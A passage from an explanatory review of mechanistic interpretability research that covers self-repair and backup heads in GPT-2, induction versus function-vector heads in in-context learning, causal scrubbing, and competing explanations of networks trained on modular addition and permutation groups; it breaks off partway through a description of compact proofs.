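Keeping the top 26 heads by denoising would leave out eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, while noising keeps all nine. But noising ranks heads too low when other heads can substitute for them. The four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising and between 15th and 128th by noising. Three of the four are still in the top 26 by noising, so noising more often ranks these backups too low than leaves them out.

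The two rankings agree when the interactions are small, which happens when the paired prompts are similar or the later layers respond almost linearly. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between noising and denoising was 0.509 when the corrupted sentence used unrelated names and 0.919 when it only swapped the two names, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural.

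Choosing similar prompts removes the disagreement because it leaves part of the mechanism untested. Both sentences in a swapped pair contain a repeated name, so the test misses most of what the repetition-detecting heads contribute. With this corruption, all four induction heads fall out of the top 26 under noising, including L5H5, which ranked second with unrelated names.

MLPs can also compensate for one another. In a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year, ablating one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Single ablations therefore understate how much these two MLPs matter together, and the study that proposed the circuit for this task had not tested combinations.

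### Self-repair after an ablation

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout might cause it in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout.

They studied prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a baseball player plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's direct effect, which is how much its output alone adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The second was the total drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total drop was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also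 disrupt later layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all later layers. In their examples, a single later attention layer increased its contribution and partly made up for the loss, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues concluded that these MLPs counterbalance the attention layers, subtracting less when an attention layer contributes less.

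A component's contribution can also rise after an ablation because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. Ablating a component changes the size of the stream, so the rescaling changes the strength of everything that remains. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) credit this explanation, and a mechanism called anti-erasure, to Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). A rise in a component's contribution after an ablation is therefore not enough to show that the component is a dedicated backup.

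### Copy suppression: 76.9% of a head and 39% of the repair

The negative name movers also take part in self-repair, and one of them, L10H7, has an unusually thorough explanation. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied it on ordinary web text as well as on the name task, and found that it mainly prevents the model from repeating words too readily. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This explains why the head looks harmful in the name task, where the right answer is a word that has already appeared.

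Their abstract gives two percentages, and both hold up, but they measure different things. The first is that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's impact. To obtain it, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier words that the model was most strongly predicting, and only the part of that output that lowers the logit of the word itself. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For comparison, they also replaced the head's whole direct effect on the output with its average. The share is:

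Effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the direct effect ablated)

The 76.9% figure is a share of one head's direct effect, averaged over web text. It leaves out the head's effects through later components, though the researchers found that most of the head's effect on the training loss is direct. Restricting only the head's output gave 81.1%, and restricting only which words it could draw on gave 95.2%, so most of the unexplained part is in the output. On the 1% of cases where ablating the head changed the predictions most, copy suppression explained 88.1%. The researchers describe 76.9% as a lower bound on how much of the head's role is copy suppression, and say they can't predict exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a word.

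The second figure, 39%, is the share of self-repair in the name task that copy suppression explains. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured the change in each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference. They then divided the combined change in the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, by the sum of all these changes. If the later components gained 2 points in total, these two heads would account for 0.78 points.

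The negative heads' contribution rises because they subtract less. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads have no prediction to suppress. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements of L10H7 agree with this. Removing it from the intact model raised the logit difference by 1.25, but removing it when the name movers were already gone lowered the difference by 0.27. Some of the remaining repair comes from heads that contribute little in the normal run and begin to promote the right name after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues found that these heads work by a different mechanism.

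### Searching for backups with the main heads removed

Gong and colleagues turned the joint ablation that exposed the backup heads into a general method, conditional co-ablation. A researcher supplies a set of main components, and the method ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main set removed. It ranks the heads by how much larger the effect is with the main set removed. The effect is the change in logits over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each token, so the researcher does not need to specify the right answer. The number of runs grows only linearly with the number of heads.

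They also prove that some comparison of this kind is necessary. A backup that is completely inactive in the normal run can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effect as a head that does nothing at all, so no score based only on these measurements can distinguish the two.

They tested the method on the eight documented backups among 141 candidate heads. They scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

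| Method | Measured in | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of ablation effect | Model without name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both, then compared | 0.941 |

Ordinary ablation is barely better than chance at finding backups. Measuring only after the removal helps, but it also picks out heads that were important all along. Conditional co-ablation does much better, though its list still includes some heads that aren't backups. Its average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, was 0.557, against 0.098 for the best gradient-based score. A version of Wang and colleagues' original approach had a slightly higher ROC-AUC, 0.971, but it requires knowing which two names to compare.

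Gong and colleagues then checked that the backups compensate for the loss of the name movers. Removing the name movers cut the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the documented backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups kept about 80% of their growth when rescaling was held fixed, so rescaling explains only part of their response.

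The method can also fill gaps in a circuit. Gong and colleagues compared how much the circuit and the full model each lose when the name movers are removed. For a circuit without the backups, the two losses differed by 0.47. Adding the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest reduced the difference to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. Choosing heads by the size of their effect after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18. But ablating the heads chosen by effect size along with the name movers changed the model's output quite differently from ablating the documented backups. The set with the best single score was therefore not the most convincing account of the mechanism, as with the naive circuit of Wang and colleagues.

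The list of eight backups rests on an arbitrary cut-off and is open to doubt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that most resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Because these heads always promote "Mary", they are weaker name movers rather than backups. L10H2 behaves more like a backup, since its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because one measures the output over the whole vocabulary and the other measures the gap between two names. But the 0.941 partly measures agreement with an imperfect list.

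Evidence from other settings is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with directly measured repair in twelve further tests. The correlation was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.123. Across eight other models, the heads they selected always improved a circuit more than randomly chosen heads did.

### What an average over prompts hides

All the shares so far are averages over prompts. Miller and colleagues found that some individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples.

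In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. The recovered share is the circuit's effect divided by the model's, which is close to zero on some prompts. If switching the input moves the model's metric by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the circuit recovers 2,100% of the effect, although the two differ by only 0.2. If the model's metric moves by 4 and the circuit's by 3, the share is 75%, but the difference is five times as large. In their experiments, relative scores tended to be worst on the prompts where the model's effect was smallest, while the absolute difference tended to grow with the model's effect. This held even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over prompts during the search can't be the main cause.

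This accounts well for scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, but is less convincing for the spread among ordinary prompts in the name task. GPT-2 small usually scores the right name several points above the wrong one, and few of its margins are near zero. Wu and colleagues also studied circuits selected by an algorithm, not the 26 heads. Reporting the absolute difference alongside the ratio for each prompt would show which explanation applies.

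They take differences between templates more seriously. In GPT-2 small and the similarly sized Pythia-160M, they searched for a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and measured how many connections the circuits shared. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Noise in the search can't explain this pattern, because it would have reduced the overlap within groups as well. Circuits also differed between templates in the name task, which supports Wang and colleagues' suspicion that their circuit was only the one most active on average.

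When templates use different circuits, a search that averages over them can return a combination that the model never uses as a whole. Suppose two templates depend on separate sets of 100 connections. A circuit made of all 200 would recover the behaviour on every prompt, but each prompt would use only half of it. Wu and colleagues infer that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be phrased in unlimited ways. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two small models and three simple tasks, but a recovered share does apply only to the templates tested.

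The effects of individual heads also vary across prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average effect. The average for L9H9 is still precise to within 0.073, because it comes from 1,000 pairs, but that margin of error is little help in predicting what the head does on any one sentence.

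## Induction heads as the source of in-context learning

The name-completion circuit, which handles one kind of sentence, includes four induction heads. An earlier Anthropic paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), made the much broader proposal that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier parts of its prompt to predict what comes next. Whether they account for most of it depends on how one measures in-context learning.

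### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later gets as far as "Durs". Two heads in different layers work together to predict "ley":

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The first "ley" now carries a record that "urs" came before it.
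2. At the second "urs", the induction head's query matches this record in the key at the first "ley", so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies "ley" from that position and raises its logit.

A one-layer model can't do this, because without the first step nothing at "ley" indicates which token came before it.

Tracing these steps through the weights of a large model is very difficult, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. When the model reads a random sequence of tokens twice, an induction head attends to the token that came after the current token's earlier copy, and raises that token's logit. Any head that does this qualifies, whatever its mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head passes on the position of the previous copy and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

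### The evidence for "most"

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, in the geometric mean. Induction heads formed during the same period.

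More than 75% of the final difference appeared in this period. Olsson and colleagues give several reasons not to "naively" attribute all of that to induction heads. For instance, a model may first learn to combine its layers during this period, which would allow many other mechanisms to form at the same time.

They offered six arguments and rated how well each supports the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

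| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and the ability appear together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads reduces the ability | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No data |
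| Some of the heads do more than literal copying | – | – | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism could do more than copy | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |

For its second argument, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" blends each position's key with the previous position's key, which lets a head match on the previous token without relying on another layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

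The strongest evidence comes from ablations. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, some of it could come from interactions between MLPs and attention, so Olsson and colleagues called the result for those models only suggestive. They had no ablations for the large series of models, which went up to 13 billion parameters. They showed examples from the largest model, including an induction head that also attends to the matching words when the model translates between English, French and German.

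The broad claim therefore rests on correlation, examples and analogy in the models that matter most for it. The abstract describes the evidence as "preliminary and indirect" and says that induction heads "might" be the mechanism.

The in-context learning score has two odd properties. Ablating most of the other heads raised it, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. The score was also nearly the same in a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters. Large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score excludes because it starts at token 50.

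### Causal scrubbing and the share of loss recovered

Even in a small model, the three-step account may omit much of what induction heads do. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to measure how much an account leaves out. The researcher states a hypothesis about which parts of the computation matter and what information they use. If the hypothesis is right, swapping any other activation for its value on a different text should make no difference. The researcher makes every permitted swap at once and measures how much the loss rises.

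A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the method to a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The Redwood researchers found two induction heads and tested them only after tokens for which induction generally predicts better than word-pair statistics. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. When they replaced both heads' outputs with outputs from another text, it rose to 0.213. They reported each hypothesis by how much of this gap it closed:

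Loss recovered = (0.213 − loss after the swaps) / (0.213 − 0.160)

The researchers' first hypothesis was the simple account, in which the induction heads' queries depend only on the current token, their keys only on the previous-token head's output, and their values only on the token to be copied. They tested each claim alone and then all three together.

| Hypothesis | What it adds or changes | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
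|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | – | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Refinement 1 | Average effect of every first-layer head attending to the current token or, for keys, the previous one | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Refinement 2 | Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Refinement 3 | Actual behaviour of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
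| Refinement 4 | For queries, treats those three heads as attending only to the current token; keys as in refinement 2 | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Refinement 5 | Exceptions in the previous-token head near quotation marks, full stops, "a", "an" and "to" | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account recovers only about a third of the loss. The researchers had asked some of Olsson's co-authors to guess the figure, and their guesses were roughly right, so these co-authors did not think the mechanism they had proposed was complete.

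The second refinement allows for matches on several tokens, so the heads can respond more strongly when "D" and "urs" both match than when only "urs" does. The third recovers the most loss, but only by leaving four heads to run as they normally do, without specifying what they compute. The researchers wanted a more specific hypothesis and accepted a drop in recovered loss from 91% to 86% to get one.

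The errors interacted much less once they were small. Under the simple account, the separate tests of queries, keys and values lose 49, 21 and 10 points. If these losses simply added up, 20% would remain, but the joint test recovered 35%. Under the third refinement, the separate tests lose 2, 3 and 3 points, which would leave 92%, and the joint test recovered 91%.

The 89% is a share of what two heads contribute, not of the model's in-context learning. The researchers measured it only after tokens they chose because induction is useful there, and they note that it falls when they count all tokens.

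### The same heads under a stricter measure

Some of the Redwood researchers returned to the question the next year, in what appears to be the same model. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, counted every token in ordinary web text and compared losses one token at a time:

Proportion explained = 1 − (average absolute change in loss under the hypothesis) / (average absolute change when the induction heads receive another text)

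The stricter measure uses absolute values, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel as they could in the averages behind the 87%. In one article, for example, "Newport Folk" appears first and "Newport Jazz" later. At the second "Newport", the original model uses induction and wrongly predicts "Folk". Swapping some of the induction heads' inputs weakens the model's induction, and it predicts "Jazz" better. The stricter measure counts this accidental improvement as another failure to match the original model.

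The simple account now explained 28.2%. Adding paths through all the first-layer heads at the relevant positions raised this to 48.6%, and matching on three tokens raised it to 55.2%.

To find what their hypothesis missed, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at the tokens where it did worst. Many were words that had appeared earlier, but after different tokens. One of the two heads was also "parroting", which means raising the logits of earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Their figures imply that the hypothesis explained 76% of the effect on text where induction helps, but only 46% on text where repeating any earlier token helps. (For the full dataset, the figures in this comparison imply 44%, not 55.2%, so the baseline was probably different.) Adding the paths for parroting brought the total explained to 73.5%.

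That last gain came from describing a second behaviour, so it doesn't show that the account of induction improved. Part of what the three-step account had missed was an induction head doing something other than induction.

### Function vectors, a rival route

Copying can't explain every case of learning from a prompt. In few-shot learning, the prompt demonstrates a task with a few examples. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model should answer "slow", a word that does not appear in the prompt.

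Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about the task. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers within the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. A head scored highly if the replacement raised the probability of the right answer.

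In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, the function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads. Adding the function vector for antonyms to the residual stream makes the model produce antonyms, even in a prompt with no examples.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
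| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These are averages over six tasks, counting only questions the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples. Todd and colleagues suggest reading them as the proportion of the model's performance that the vector encodes. But the experiment is a form of denoising, so it doesn't show that the model depends on these heads. In few-shot prompts, some of the heads attend like induction heads, but not all of them do so on other repeated text.

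### Ablating both kinds of head

Earlier ablations had suggested that few-shot learning depends on induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that ablating 1% of the induction heads substantially reduced few-shot learning. According to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), this ablation reduced the benefit from examples by up to 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

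Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ablated induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on how strongly it acted as each type and removed between 1% and 20% of all heads, starting with the highest scores. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

At first, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads did more damage, especially in larger models, but the two effects converged as the researchers removed more heads.

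The top induction heads and the top function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. As researchers remove more heads of one kind, they also remove more of the other.

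Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when removing function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a great deal. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect. The results are curves over the number of heads removed, so there is no single percentage to compare with Redwood's 89%.

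The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads by design. Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers, but selected induction heads by their attention patterns on random tokens. They used separate tasks for scoring and testing, which prevents a head from scoring well only because it suits the test tasks. But the exclusion rule still leaves in place the induction heads that help most with few-shot answers. The result supports the narrower claim that, in larger models, heads that match and copy repeated tokens add little to few-shot accuracy unless they also carry task information.

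Not all function-vector heads help the model answer correctly. In three Pythia models, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that heads sensitive to the answers in the examples include both "writers", which promote the correct answer, and "cancellers", which oppose it. Removing a group containing both measures only their net effect.

### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

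Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined, but the researchers saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads.

They conjecture that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Another possibility is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall as they start to perform other functions. The evidence against this is that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still considerably impairs in-context learning.

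Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising throughout training. Induction heads may therefore have been responsible for much of the early ability but little of the final ability. Olsson and colleagues themselves had raised this possibility.

### Two denominators for "most of in-context learning"

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the difference between their conclusion and earlier ones mainly to the choice of measure. In models above 345 million parameters, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads when they measured few-shot accuracy, but the ranking reversed when they measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Both results can be true of the same model, because ordinary text contains many repeated names and phrases, while few-shot prompts often require an answer that the model has to produce rather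 than copy.

Olsson and colleagues distinguished two meanings of in-context learning and said they meant falling loss. The few-shot result therefore does not refute their claim, though it refutes a common reading of it. However, the induction heads' advantage on falling loss shrank as models grew, which is a more serious problem because it weakens the argument from small models to large ones. In the smallest models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, neither kind of head affected falling loss much more than random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found their clearest effects in small models.

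Induction heads account for more of the behaviour when it is simply copying, though not always all of it. On synthetic token sequences, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance.

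*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that five identified induction heads accounted for 60.8% of a model's gain from in-context copying. Removing the wider group of heads they belong to eliminated virtually all of the gain, although most of the other heads had little effect individually, as with the backup name movers. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head in each of eight small models. It found clear effects in some models but not in the GPT-2 family, and the MLP in the same layer mattered at least as much as the head. It concludes only that induction circuits are "causally implicated" in in-context learning.

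The share of in-context learning attributed to induction heads also depends on how they are defined. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that copy whole words or meanings instead of individual tokens. When Feucht and colleagues removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The paper argues that the concept-level heads may matter more broadly for in-context learning. Counting them as induction heads would bring the evidence closer to the original hypothesis, which included approximate matches. But *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) penalised the usual induction attention pattern during training, and some models still learned to repeat random sequences by reading the information from neighbouring positions, a route that a search for the standard pattern would miss.

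The most direct test of the two measures together comes from *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which compared a standard model with one that gains layers during training and one that reuses the same layers several times. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. In tests that removed 9% of the heads on running text of 4,096 tokens, function-vector heads mattered more after the first few tokens, but their effect soon levelled off. The effect of removing induction heads kept growing with position, and in the two modified models it eventually became the larger of the two.

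## Group arithmetic in small networks: near-complete fits that disagree

Every account of induction heads left a sizeable part of the behaviour unexplained. Researchers have come closer to fully explaining small networks trained on a single arithmetic task, where they know the rule exactly and can check every possible input. But two teams studying the same kind of network each reported a complete explanation, and the explanations differed.

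### Modular addition as rotation

Modular addition works like a clock face, returning to zero at a fixed number called the modulus. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum, 126, exceeds 113 by 13. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised the training sums, but only began to get the others right after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

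Nanda and colleagues propose that the trained network turns numbers into angles. It does so at five frequencies, each with its own angle per unit. At frequency 14, for example, each unit is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°. The sum above, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses to illustrate the task, then works as follows:

1. The embedding converts 55 to 293.1° and 71 to 286.7°, ignoring full turns, and stores the sine and cosine of each.
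2. The attention and MLP layers use the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and the matching one for sines, to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle, 219.8°.
3. For each possible answer, the output weights compute the cosine of the difference between 219.8° and that answer's own angle. The angle for 13 is also 219.8°, so 13 scores cos 0° = 1, the maximum.

A single frequency leaves almost no margin between the correct answer, 13, and the closest wrong one. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 21 is only 3.2° away from 13 and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from all five frequencies. With equal weights, 13 would score 5 and 21 would score 1.4.

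The account predicts that every logit is a weighted sum of five cosines. Nanda and colleagues fitted the five weights to the network's 1.4 million logits and explained 95% of their variance. The fit was weaker for individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic function of sines and cosines at one frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

The most convincing evidence was that the network performed better without the part of its computation that the formula left out. Replacing the logits with the fitted formula lowered the test loss, already only 0.00000024, by 80%. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The account also helped to explain grokking. With only the five frequencies kept, the loss began to fall well before the network's ordinary test loss did, so the mechanism was forming before it showed in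 the network's answers.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as the algorithm that grokked networks learn. But *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found transformers doing modular addition with either a "Clock" algorithm, which adds angles as above, or a less familiar "Pizza" algorithm.

A good fit to the logits is weaker evidence than it looks for one such algorithm over another. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe a related algorithm whose logits contain the same cosines, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs, |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, where *w* is the angle per unit. The formula that Nanda and colleagues fitted lacks this factor but would still explain 8/π², or 81%, of the variance in such logits.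 It explains 95% in their network, and the relevant baseline for that figure is 81% rather than zero.

### Two explanations of the same network

A permutation is a reordering of a set of items, and carrying out one permutation after another gives a third. The 120 permutations of five items form a group called S₅. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to take two permutations and output their combination. Their main network had an embedding for each input, one layer of neurons and an output layer, with no attention. Each neuron applied a ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

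Their proposed algorithm generalises the rotation account. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(*a*) to each permutation *a* so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. The network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), and, for each possible answer *c*, computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*. For the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), the term Nanda and colleagues found.

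Two representations, called "sign" and "standard", explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with the prediction again reduced the loss, this time by 70%. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, and the matrices for *a*, *b* and *ab* explained 88.0% of their variance.

That 88.0% is a poor guide to how much of the neurons' activity affects the output. The output layer uses only ρ(*ab*), which accounts for 11.3% of the variance. When Chughtai and colleagues removed this component, the loss rose from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random. Removing the components for ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), which account for 76.7%, did not change the loss. This is a real case of the earlier two-coordinate example, in which the coordinate with little variance determined the output.

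The researchers concluded that they could "completely characterize" the family of circuits that networks learn for this task. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, then rebuilt the setup for permutations of five and six items and also claimed to have completely reverse-engineered the network, but they described a different algorithm.

They had noticed that many neurons received only a few distinct input values. Suppose the first permutation moves item 1 to some position *j*, and the second moves whatever is in position *i* to position 5. Together they move item 1 to position 5 exactly when *i* = *j*. In their account, one neuron tests for this by assigning 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the five possible values of *j*, and the opposite number to the matching value of *i*, so the two numbers add to zero only when *i* = *j*. If the neuron is active, item 1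 cannot have ended up in position 5. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases where the ReLU turns a negative sum into zero. With neurons for all 25 pairs of item and position, the network can identify the combined permutation by elimination.

Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron's inputs were nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup (a smaller group inside S₅). A coset is a set such as "all permutations that move item 1 to position 3". They wrote that the earlier team had studied "the exact same model and setting" and reached completely different conclusions.

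### Interventions that a different algorithm also passes

Stander and colleagues tested their account by altering the network. For instance, if neurons work by cancellation, reversing the sign of one input's embedding should destroy performance, while reversing both should preserve it. The results agreed with the account.

Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so these networks cannot use the coset algorithm.

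| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it, because networks that use a different algorithm respond in much the same way and pass too.

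Wu and colleagues also found gaps in both accounts. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the ReLUs multiply matrices. The coset account required a neuron's inputs to cancel for the right pairs of permutations, but did not rule out near-cancellation for many other pairs, which would make the network unreliable. It also left the output weights largely unspecified and omitted the output layer's bias, which turned out to be large.

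Their own account keeps the observations of both teams. The 4×4 matrices of the standard representation rearrange five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, much as the rotations of a tetrahedron rearrange its corners. Wu and colleagues call such a collection a ρ-set. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, *b* and *b′*. For inputs *x* and *y*, the circuit's contribution to the logit of answer *z* is:

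*f*(*z* | *x*, *y*) = −Σ *b* · ρ(*x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹)*b′* × ReLU(*v* · (*b* − *b′*))

The sum runs over all pairs, and *v* is a fixed vector. When *z* is the right answer, *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹ is the identity, so the first factor is *b* · *b′*. This is largest when *b* and *b′* are the same vector, but then the ReLU factor is zero. The right answer therefore avoids the largest penalties, while a wrong answer can match two different vectors and incur them.

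Both earlier observations follow from this. A neuron's response to an input is a combination of entries from a representation matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues found. The response also takes only one value for each vector in the set, so it is constant on cosets. The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than another representation of the same dimension. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has 10 vectors and needs 100 neurons.

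The original teams had therefore described different properties of the same neurons, and neither had worked out how the neurons combine. Their accounts seem incomplete rather than wrong.

### Grading an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts with a method that Gross and colleagues had introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The aim is to prove that a network is right on at least some percentage of inputs. For S₅, one can simply run all 14,400 pairs. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible, in four steps:

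1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the right answer's logit beats every other in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
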